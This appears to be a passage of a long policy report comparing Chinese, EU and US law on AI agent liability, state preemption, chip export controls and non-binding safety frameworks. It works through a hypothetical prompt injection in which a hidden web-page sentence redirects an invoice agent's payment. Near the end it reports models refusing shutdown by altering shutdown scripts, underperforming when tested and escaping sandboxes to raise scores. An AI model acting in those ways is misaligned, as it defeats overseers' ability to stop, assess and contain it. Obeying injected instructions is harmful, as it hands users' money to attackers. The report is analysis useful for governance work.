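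In the full English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, point 6 distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization, and those the agent may make by itself. Users should keep the right to know what an agent decides and the final say over it, and an agent should not exceed its authorization.

The opinions don't sort particular actions into these levels, so they don't settle the roofer's case. A payment to an unfamiliar account looks like a decision that needs authorization, but the manager had authorized every payment under €10,000, and this one was within the limit. The agent exceeded its authorization only if that permission was limited to payments to people the manager really owed. It is also unclear whether the "user" with the final say is the manager, who runs the agent, or the owners, whose money it spends.

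Point 11 calls for stricter control in "sensitive sectors and key industries". The CAC and each sector's regulator are to decide where companies may use agents, and to introduce filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields such as office work, the opinions rely on reporting, platform rules and companies' own compliance assessments. Using an agent to pay a property manager's invoices could count as office work, although the agent handles other people's savings.

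None of this is yet an enforceable duty. The preamble, in the bilingual text that Sinocism published, cites the State Council's "AI+" policy for spreading AI through the economy as the reason for the opinions, but cites no statute. The official English notice, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls them guidelines and describes four groups of measures, none of which concerns penalties. Point 11 refers to filing and recalls "in accordance with laws", so a regulator would need a power from another legal instrument to order a recall.

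English versions make the opinions sound firmer than they are. Geopolitechs' translation uses "shall" where Sinocism's uses "we will", and the Chinese sentences on basic principles contain no word for either. Zhao's title includes the opinions among China's new "rules". The opinions show what regulators intend to require, and a company would be wise to prepare for it, but of the six coverage questions, they fail the one on enforcement.

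### Fault in the Chinese courts

The owners' claim would therefore depend on ordinary civil law. China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, gave guidance on that law on 7 September 2026 in its *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law*. The *Opinions* make fault the default rule. Unless a statute provides for strict liability or presumes fault, a person who suffers harm must show that the defendant was at fault. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that the *Opinions* too are a policy document and create no new law. They still matter a great deal in practice because they tell judges across the country how to apply the Civil Code and other binding statutes.

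Article 3 lists what a judge should weigh: how the AI was used, its degree of autonomy, its transparency, the risks, what the developer and provider did and could technically have done to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. For the €8,000 payment, the factors on prevention count against the software firm, which could easily have made approval of new accounts compulsory, while those on foresight and control count against the manager, who set the limit.

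Other parts of the opinion fit agents less well. Article 7 makes the provider of a generative AI service liable if it fails to act promptly after a victim reports content that harms personality rights, such as reputation or privacy. Reporting helps when a chatbot keeps repeating a false accusation, but not after an agent makes a single payment. Sun (2026), in *规则转译*, reads the opinion as placing AI in physical goods, such as self-driving cars, under product liability, while generative AI mainly outputs digital information. An invoice agent has no physical form but does more than output information.

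The laboratory would probably not be liable. *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (程, 2026), a commentary in the Beijing News, reports that developers who share code modules free and open-source, and state their functions and security risks, may not be liable. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the developer of free software can't control what others later do with it. But the rule is in the opinion's section on intellectual property disputes, and a complete set of model weights may not be a "code module". A court could still find the laboratory not liable under Article 2, which requires judges to consider the different degrees of control that open and closed models allow.

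If the software firm and the manager were both at fault, the court could divide the loss. Shen describes this for crashes caused by both a defect in a car with driver assistance and a careless driver. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, each party pays according to its share of responsibility, and they pay equally if nobody can determine the shares. For the roofer's invoice, an equal split would be €4,000 each.

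The owners must first prove what happened. As 程 points out, the developer has the algorithm, the platform has the operating data and the victim usually has neither. The opinion lets a court accept the victim's account of a document if the company that holds it refuses without good reason to produce it. Fang (2026) concludes in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, a generally favorable assessment, that the test for fault and the limits of the exemptions for open and closed models are still hard to apply.

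An earlier Chinese ruling, which Sixth Tone reported, bears on whether a company can deny responsibility for its agent's actions. A user surnamed Liang sued over false information from a chatbot that had also promised him compensation. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI has no legal personality and can't make a binding declaration by itself, and that the developer had not authorized the chatbot to speak for the company. The property manager, by contrast, did authorize its agent to act, giving it a bank account and permission to spend.

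### The EU: many duties, none about this payment

The AI Act treats the laboratory as the provider of a general-purpose model, the software firm as the provider of an AI system and the property manager as a deployer. The software firm does not also become the model's provider if its fine-tuning stays below the Commission's one-third guideline.

A provider normally has to give companies that build on its model information about the model's capabilities and limitations. Article 53 waives this duty for a model under a free and open-source license if its weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses systemic risk. The laboratory still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. So the exemption removes the duty that would have been most useful to the software firm, on the assumption that an open model needs less paperwork because anyone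 can examine it. (Not every open-weight model qualifies. The Commission's guidelines exclude licenses that forbid commercial use, for example.)

Annex III does not list paying invoices, so the agent is not a high-risk system. Under the Act, the software firm therefore has no duty to make it resistant to attacks or to design it for human oversight, and the manager has no duty to supervise it.

If the manager started using the same agent to assess people's creditworthiness, it would become the system's provider under Article 25 once the postponed high-risk rules apply, because credit scoring is a listed high-risk use. A company becomes a provider if it turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one. The manager would then be responsible for testing, documenting and securing software it did not write. The software firm would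 have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

The Cyber Resilience Act addresses the problem more directly. From December 2027, it will require makers of most digital products to sell them without known exploitable weaknesses and to keep them secure afterwards. The software firm would struggle to argue that prompt injection was an unknown weakness.

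The owners mainly want their money, and EU law offers them little help. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would not have helped the owners much anyway, because to use the presumption they would have had to show that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, and the AI Act places no such duty on anyone in this case.

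The EU's new Product Liability Directive has passed and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove fault, and a court can presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control is liable as a manufacturer. An attack by a third party does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage.

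However, the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. Its recitals also exclude pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination, which are among the harms that software is most likely to cause. The €8,000 is pure economic loss, so the owners almost certainly can't claim it.

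If the hidden sentence had instead made the agent switch off the heating in January, and frozen pipes had burst in the flats, the owners could have claimed against the software firm for their ruined furniture. The directive exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product is liable for the defect. It is debatable whether a laboratory is acting commercially when it gives away a model to attract paying customers.

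To recover the stolen money, the owners can rely only on national law, mainly through their contract with the manager. The manager could try to recover its loss from the software firm, but the firm's terms of sale probably cap what it will pay.

### The United States: old law for new agents

No US federal statute assigns liability for what AI agents do. Zhao notes that the United States has no nationwide standard like the Chinese court's opinion and that judges apply state law case by case.

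Some of that law was written with automated transactions in mind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. Much like the Hangzhou court, it states that a program can't be an agent in the legal sense. The manager therefore can't tell the bank that the agent, not the company, ordered the payment.

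The bank is probably not liable either. Federal law limits what consumers lose through unauthorized electronic transfers, but a property manager's business account falls under state commercial law, which usually leaves the loss with the customer if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. The agent used the manager's real credentials, so the procedure worked as intended.

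The owners' best claim is against the manager, for breach of contract or for carelessness with money it held for them. A claim against the software firm or the laboratory is much weaker, because courts in most states don't award damages for purely financial losses under product liability and leave those losses to contract law. The owners have no contract with either company, and licenses for open models usually disclaim all liability.

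Cases against software makers have gone further when someone suffered personal harm. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could sue the supplier of screening software for discrimination, on the theory that the supplier acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Neither theory applies easily to the theft of €8,000.

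Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law removes only that defense, so they can still deny that they were careless or blame one another. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further and create a federal product liability claim for AI systems.

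| Party | China | European Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | Probably nothing, because the release was open | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Software firm | A share of the loss, if at fault | Whatever its contract with the manager provides | Whatever its contract with the manager provides |
| Property manager | A share of the loss, if at fault, and its contractual duties to the owners | Its contractual duties to the owners | Its contractual duties to the owners, and care of their money |

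The manager is the smallest company and knows the least about the model, but it faces legal risk in China, the European Union and the United States. The owners have a realistic direct claim against the software firm for the stolen money only in China.

### When several agents cause the harm

When only one agent is involved, a court can at least start with the company that ran it. The starting point is less clear if the manager uses one supplier's agent to read documents and another's to make payments. The reading agent processes the criminal's sentence on the web page and reports the new bank details as fact. The paying agent, which never processed the web page, acts on that report as its instructions require.

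Automated systems can interact harmfully without an attacker. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were offering a textbook on flies for over a million dollars each. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round raised the prices by about 27 percent, until the more expensive copy cost more than $23 million. Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller had kept a fixed price. Nobody bought the book, but the same pattern in electricity prices or rents would harm people.

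Most of the rules courts use to hold several parties liable for the same harm require each party to have done something wrong. Article 1172 of China's Civil Code divides a loss among people who each committed a tort. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had both fired carelessly towards a third man, and one of them had hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. But when two AI agents cause harm together, there may be no careless party and no defective product, because the harm can come from a bad interaction between agents that each work as their makers intended.

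Evidence is also harder to obtain. Each company holds the log of its own agent, perhaps in a different country, and each log may show no fault by itself. The Chinese rule on withheld documents doesn't help if every company willingly hands over its records and none of the records shows what caused the loss.

Suppliers also cannot easily test for such interactions. Fifty agents make 1,225 possible pairs, not counting larger groups, and each supplier can update its agent at any time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a simpler case in this respect because OpenAI ran all of them and could have stopped the evaluation.

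China's agent opinions propose research on some of the missing infrastructure, including registration platforms, digital identities for agents and methods for resolving conflicts between them. An identity system would help a victim find out who ran each agent, but it would not establish which of them, if any, was at fault.

### Developer or deployer

Some of those who want to put the main duty on the developer argue that one improvement to a model can protect every business that uses it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent ignores 99 percent of the hidden instructions it meets, and that it meets 200 a year. Two will succeed on average. If 10,000 businesses run agents on the same model, that makes 20,000 successful attacks a year. A developer that raised the resistance to 99.9 percent would prevent 18,000 of them, and the businesses would only have to install the new version.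 Most deployers also can't judge a model's safety, so requiring them to do so wouldn't protect anyone.

When the Chinese court's adjudication committee reviewed the draft opinion, members wanted judges to restrain the profit motive of developers and providers and make them take more responsibility for safety, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).

The argument for holding the deployer liable is that it decides what the agent may do. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. The property manager can require a person to approve every new bank account, which takes a few phone calls a month. If that person catches nine bad changes in ten, the manager's expected number of successful attacks falls from 2 a year to 0.2, with no change to the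 model. The laboratory can't do this, because it doesn't know that its model is paying roofers. It also can't correct old copies of an open-weight model, and 程 warns that strict liability would tend to crush open-source communities and small developers before it hurt large companies.

The effects of the two precautions multiply, so using only one forgoes most of the benefit. With both, the manager could expect 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one in fifty years. The choice between developer and deployer also leaves out the software firm, which in this example has the strongest claim to be the cheapest avoider. It connected a model that reads strangers' text to a tool that spends money, and it could have made human approval the default for all its customers. For open-weight models, a sensible division would make the original developer responsible for testing and disclosure, the modifier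 for the tools and permissions it adds, and the deployer for the limits it sets.

Traffic law offers a model for dividing responsibility between supplier and user. Daily Economic News' *“临危甩锅”成历史* (2026) describes a draft revision of China's road safety law, which legislators first considered in August 2026. While a car's self-driving function is active, its manufacturer or importer would face the penalties for traffic violations. The ordinary rules for drivers would apply when the function is off or the car only assists the driver. The three levels of decision for agents could work the same way, with the user answering for decisions it makes or approves and the supplier for those the agent makes alone. But a car records when its driver hands over control, whereas a payment made under a standing permission to pay anything under €10,000 could count as the user's decision or the agent's. Suppliers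 would have good reason to write terms that always treated it as the user's.

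## Federal and state rules, and services that cross borders

The companies involved in a single payment by an AI agent may be in different states or countries, each with its own rules. Even a rule that covers the system, the harm and the responsible party can't address a risk if the rule does not apply across a border or if a higher level of government has overridden it.

### How preemption makes a gap

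Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly by writing in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find preemption when a company couldn't obey both laws, when a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one, or when federal rules cover a subject so completely that they leave no room for state rules.

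A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling. HIPAA's privacy rule is a floor, so states may give patients more protection but not less. A ceiling stops states from going further, which leaves a gap wherever the federal law does not cover a harm that the state law addressed.

This has already happened in health insurance. ERISA, a 1974 federal law on employee benefits, preempts most state laws that relate to employers' health plans. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court held that ERISA blocked patients from suing their insurers under state law for refusing to pay for treatment. The patients could still claim the value of the treatment under ERISA, but not compensation for the injuries that followed. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the ruling but urged Congress and the Court to revisit a system that left a "regulatory vacuum".

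### Two years of attempts

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill also failed.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also told the FTC to explain when a state law that requires changes to truthful AI output would conflict with the federal ban on deception.

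An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, because it directs federal agencies and not the states. An agency's rule can do so only if Congress gave the agency that power. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

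Congress has that power, and in March 2026 the White House sent it recommendations for a national framework that would stop states from regulating AI development. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. The draft would freeze state laws for three years and require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer groups opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

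GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that the bill's three-year freeze would apply to state laws on AI development. It would probably suspend much of California's SB 53 but leave alone a law on how employers use AI. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offers something in return, including an audit every six months, but such audits can't replace a duty to report an incident within 15 days. Determining whether the bill would open a gap requires comparing state and federal duties one by one.

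By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law, and the voluntary accord that the White House signed with AI companies in September did not displace any state rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state rules to persist after the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

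### What became of Colorado's law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the broadest state law on AI. It required developers and deployers of systems used for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" against groups that civil rights law protects. Trump's order named it as a law that might force AI models to produce false results.

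The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 14 May Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the repeal, since Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the act when he signed it.

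The new law requires companies to tell people when an automated system plays a significant part in an important decision about them. Someone who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and seek a human review. The law drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world results. This description is generous because, although a person can contest her own result, no one has an AI-specific duty to check whether the system treats whole groups worse.

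*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement of even the narrower law is suspended because of xAI's suit against the earlier act. Colorado's gap therefore opened without federal preemption. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that in July a federal proposal against state AI laws still cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

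### A hiring tool that prefers men

Suppose a warehouse company with sites in Illinois and Colorado buys software that ranks job applicants. The supplier trained it on the records of past employees, who were mostly men. Without anyone intending a difference, 100 of 500 male applicants get an interview (20 percent), compared with 60 of 500 equally qualified women (12 percent).

Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits hiring methods that have an unequal effect, even an unintended one, unless the employer can show that the method is related to the job and necessary for the business. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate is evidence of such an effect if it is below four-fifths of the rate of the group selected most often. The women's rate here is three-fifths of the men's.

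The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates job discrimination, is unlikely to act on it. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to give cases about unequal effects the lowest priority, and that September the EEOC moved to close its pending ones. A rejected woman can still sue on her own, as the applicant in the Workday case did. But to prove an unequal effect she needs the figures for all 1,000 applicants, and she sees only her own rejection. She may not know that software was involved.

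Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect in hiring. It also requires them to give notice that they use AI. A woman in Illinois can complain to a state agency that has not abandoned such cases. A woman in Colorado will have a right to notice and an explanation from 2027, if the state can enforce its law.

| | Federal law | Illinois | Colorado, from January 2027 |
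| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must the employer disclose its use of AI? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must it explain a rejection? | No | No | Yes |
| Is an unequal effect enough? | Yes | Yes | Left to general civil rights law |
| Who enforces it? | Applicants, and in theory the EEOC | State agency and applicants | Attorney General, with enforcement suspended |

None of the three would give her the selection rates for men and women before she sued. New York City does require employers to publish such figures for automated hiring tools, but few have.

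On paper, federal law satisfies all six coverage questions here because an applicant can enforce it. In practice, much depends on state notice rules. A federal law that preempted those rules and left Title VII unchanged would keep the discrimination illegal but make it much harder to discover.

### One rule or fifty

Much of the cost of complying with a state law does not depend on a company's size. Suppose twenty states have their own AI laws and complying with each costs $50,000 a year. The total of $1 million is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales, but 10 percent for one with $10 million.

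The burden on companies depends on how the laws differ. If one law is stricter than another, a company can follow the stricter one everywhere. Texas, for example, prohibits building or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and does not accept an unequal effect alone as proof of intent. An employer whose software meets the Illinois standard on effects would normally meet the Texas standard too. The three state laws on frontier models are even more alike. Companies have stronger grounds to complain about differing forms, deadlines and definitions, which add paperwork but no protection.

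The argument from effects on other states is more persuasive for AI development. A company trains a model once, for everyone, so a California rule on training affects people in Ohio who have no vote in California. The courts may not prevent this. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers house pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. That leaves Congress to decide when one state's rules reach too far. Buzbee's theory also favors a single regulator, since one with sole charge of a problem can't leave it to other regulators, but it assumes that such a regulator exists.

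For now it mostly doesn't, and this is the best argument for state action. A state's mistake also affects fewer people than a national one and may be easier to correct, as Colorado showed by rewriting its act within two years. States can also try different ideas. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has required employers who give legal notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI played a part. If few employers report that it did, or if the answers prove meaningless, other states can avoid the same mistake.

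These arguments don't apply equally to every kind of rule. Employers already deal with different state laws on wages, leave and discrimination, so a state rule on hiring software requires little new from them. A national standard would help most with rules on training AI models, but removing state law before that standard exists would also leave the largest gap there.

### Renting the chips that exporters could not ship

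Export controls leave a similar gap between countries. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, extended them in 2023 to Chinese companies' operations outside China. Greenberg Traurig notes that in May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they need a license to send such chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the company will receive them in another country.

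But a Chinese company could rent the same chips from someone else. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. A Malaysian data center could therefore lawfully buy Nvidia chips and let a Beijing laboratory train a model on them, because no chip went to China or to a Chinese company.

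Chinese companies commonly train models abroad and run them for customers in China, where less powerful chips are enough, according to the Chinese magazine *Caijing*. This was illegal only in special cases, such as when the company was on a US blacklist, hid its identity behind a shell company or smuggled the chips home. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using a cluster in Thailand to train its Kimi models. Within weeks BIS was examining how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

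Chinese companies expected the change. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November that several were trying to reserve capacity abroad. BIS released an interim rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing controls.

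The rule requires a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a later change of use, such as when a data center that bought chips for local customers starts renting them to Chinese ones. Separately, exporters now need a license to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

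"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's speed that accounts for the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H200s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. The rule therefore stops the rental of very large clusters, but a customer willing to wait could still train a fairly capable model on a cluster below the TPP threshold.

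A customer might also split its work among several data centers. The rule adds together "linked" facilities that share work over a network, which should cover a single large training run across several sites but might not cover separate experiments at unconnected sites. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

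Data centers that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which matters most to operators who need more American chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would give BIS explicit power over remote access, but the Senate has not voted on it.

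### China's line between a technology and a service

On 16 October 2026, a month before the American rule, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. A model's technology would meet the draft's tests if, for example, the model took 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten in certain assessments, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The draft doesn't identify these assessments.

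China's commerce ministry looks mainly at whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For models sold abroad, Xinhua reports that the ministry's controls don't cover access through an app, website or programming interface, or a light version that runs on a customer's device. The ministry does count installing a restricted model on servers abroad as an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud may get a license automatically.

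If a bank in Jakarta wanted to use a Chinese laboratory's restricted model, the two countries' rules would treat the bank's options differently.

| How the bank uses the model | China's draft catalogue | US chip rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over the internet, from servers in China | Not an export | Controls on shipping chips to China |
| Over the internet, from the laboratory's own cloud in Singapore | Export, perhaps with an automatic license | License to ship any advanced chips to the laboratory, because it is a Chinese company |
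| On the bank's own servers in Jakarta | Export that needs a license | License to ship the chips to Indonesia |
| From weights that are already public | Not covered | License to ship the chips to Indonesia |

The United States has brought remote access within its export controls, while China proposes to leave it out of its own. Each choice fits the country's interests, since American officials want to limit China's computing power and Chinese companies want to sell services abroad without handing over the technology. The proposals also leave Chinese laboratories unsure whether training a model on a foreign company's servers abroad would itself be an export, a question researchers have raised, according to EconoTimes. If it is, the laboratories could need permission from Beijing to move the technology and from Washington to use the chips.

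Neither set of rules does much to protect the bank's customers. Export controls determine who may have a technology but seldom require the resulting service to be safe. One exception in the Chinese draft is a ban on exporting technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. The ministry defends the ban partly as a way to keep such tools from attackers who could threaten everyone's security. The draft was open for comment until 15 November, and so far only a duty to register certain transfers applies.

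### Reaching a provider abroad

Governments use different tests to decide whether their AI laws apply to a foreign company. China's 2023 generative AI measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is. If a foreign service breaks Chinese law, Article 20 directs the CAC to have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking access. Blocking protects people in China without the provider's cooperation, but it takes the whole service away and can't compensate anyone already harmed.

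The EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a system or general-purpose model on the EU market. Article 2 adds foreign providers and deployers if the output of their system is "used in the Union". If a shop chain in Berlin pays a recruitment firm in Bangalore to rank job applicants with software that runs only in India, the Act covers both the firm and the software's supplier because the ranking is used in Berlin. The duties for high-risk hiring systems don't apply until December 2027. A recital limits the rule on foreign systems to output that someone intends for use in the EU, so the Act doesn't cover a supplier just because an EU tourist brings its chatbot's answers home.

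Whether a US state law applies usually depends on where the affected person is. Colorado's new law protects Colorado residents, and the Illinois rule protects people who work or apply for work in Illinois. A court must also have power over the company, which generally requires the company to have directed business at the state. If the defendant is in China, a plaintiff normally has to deliver the court papers through China's Ministry of Justice, which can take many months.

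Laws often apply to foreign companies that regulators cannot force to pay fines. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined the American company Clearview AI more than €90 million for building a face recognition database from pictures on the internet. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that EU law applies to it. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in 2025, alleging that it had ignored the fines. To reduce this problem, the AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but it exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk.

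Laws also tend to protect a country's own residents rather than its companies' foreign customers. China's measures mostly don't apply to a chatbot that a Chinese company offers only abroad. The AI Act bans certain systems from the EU market, but it doesn't stop an EU company from selling the same system to a buyer elsewhere. SB 53, however, covers a frontier model that a company develops in California even if all its users are in other countries.

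### Weights already downloaded

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no border rule can recover the copies. *Caijing* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can copy in a little over three hours.

The three jurisdictions have largely accepted this. China's draft excludes technology that is already public. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule created an export category for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it never covered published weights. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the category. In the EU, a provider of an open model may have duties when it releases the model, but it has no duty to recover the copies. If a person in Texas downloads a Chinese model and uses it to harass someone in France,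 French law may cover the harassment, but the French police would need American help to find the person.

The largest models still need expensive hardware. Holding that 1.4-terabyte file in memory would take at least ten H200 chips, so most people will use such a model through a company that hosts it. Authorities can find a hosting company more easily than they can find a private user, if the company is in a country willing to act. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up only about 3.5 gigabytes in the same format and runs on an ordinary laptop, so people can use it without a hosting company that authorities could find.

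## Rules that are voluntary, postponed or weakly enforced

An authority can find a large hosting company, but it can do little unless the company has a duty to reduce the risk, the duty is in force and a breach has consequences. In 2026, China, the EU and the US all named serious AI risks in official documents that do not meet all three conditions.

### Loss of control in China's framework

On 14 September 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and recommended responses. TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance, with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

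Since its first version in 2024, the framework has covered loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the first version did not rule out a future AI that copied itself and sought power. Version 2.0, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

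Both versions described a possible future, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also lists things that models have reportedly done. Some refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Some deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were in a test. Others broke out of an isolated environment into real outside systems to raise their test scores, which closely matches the attack on Hugging Face.

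The preface says that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. It leaves open whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control, and it calls for vigilance.

Version 3.0 has a separate category for agents, which covers misused permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. It also has a nine-page appendix on managing agents' risks. The hidden sentence that redirected the roofer's payment would fall under faulty planning, which includes outsiders hijacking an agent's goal. TC260 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may attack other computers on its own initiative.

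### A yardstick for regulators

The framework is non-binding guidance. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. He also expects companies that follow it to win more trust from customers.

If an agent deleted a customer's files, for example, the CAC could not punish the developer for ignoring the framework. But China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to take "necessary measures" to keep their services secure, and the CAC could consult the framework to decide which measures were necessary. A court could also consult it when considering what the developer could technically have done to prevent the harm, one of the factors in the Supreme People's Court's September opinion.

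The framework may also show which binding rules will come next, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested about version 2.0. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expected that version's five risk levels to lead to new national standards. Binding rules did follow for emotional dependence. Version 2.0 listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk in September 2025, and the CAC's companion measures were in force ten months later. Loss of control has been in the framework for two years, but no binding rule is aimed at it.

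Chinese officials may have considered the risk less urgent. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, judging it unlikely to occur soon. The ranking predates the July attack. Another issue of the newsletter found that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI but created no new binding duties for developers.

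### The White House Accord

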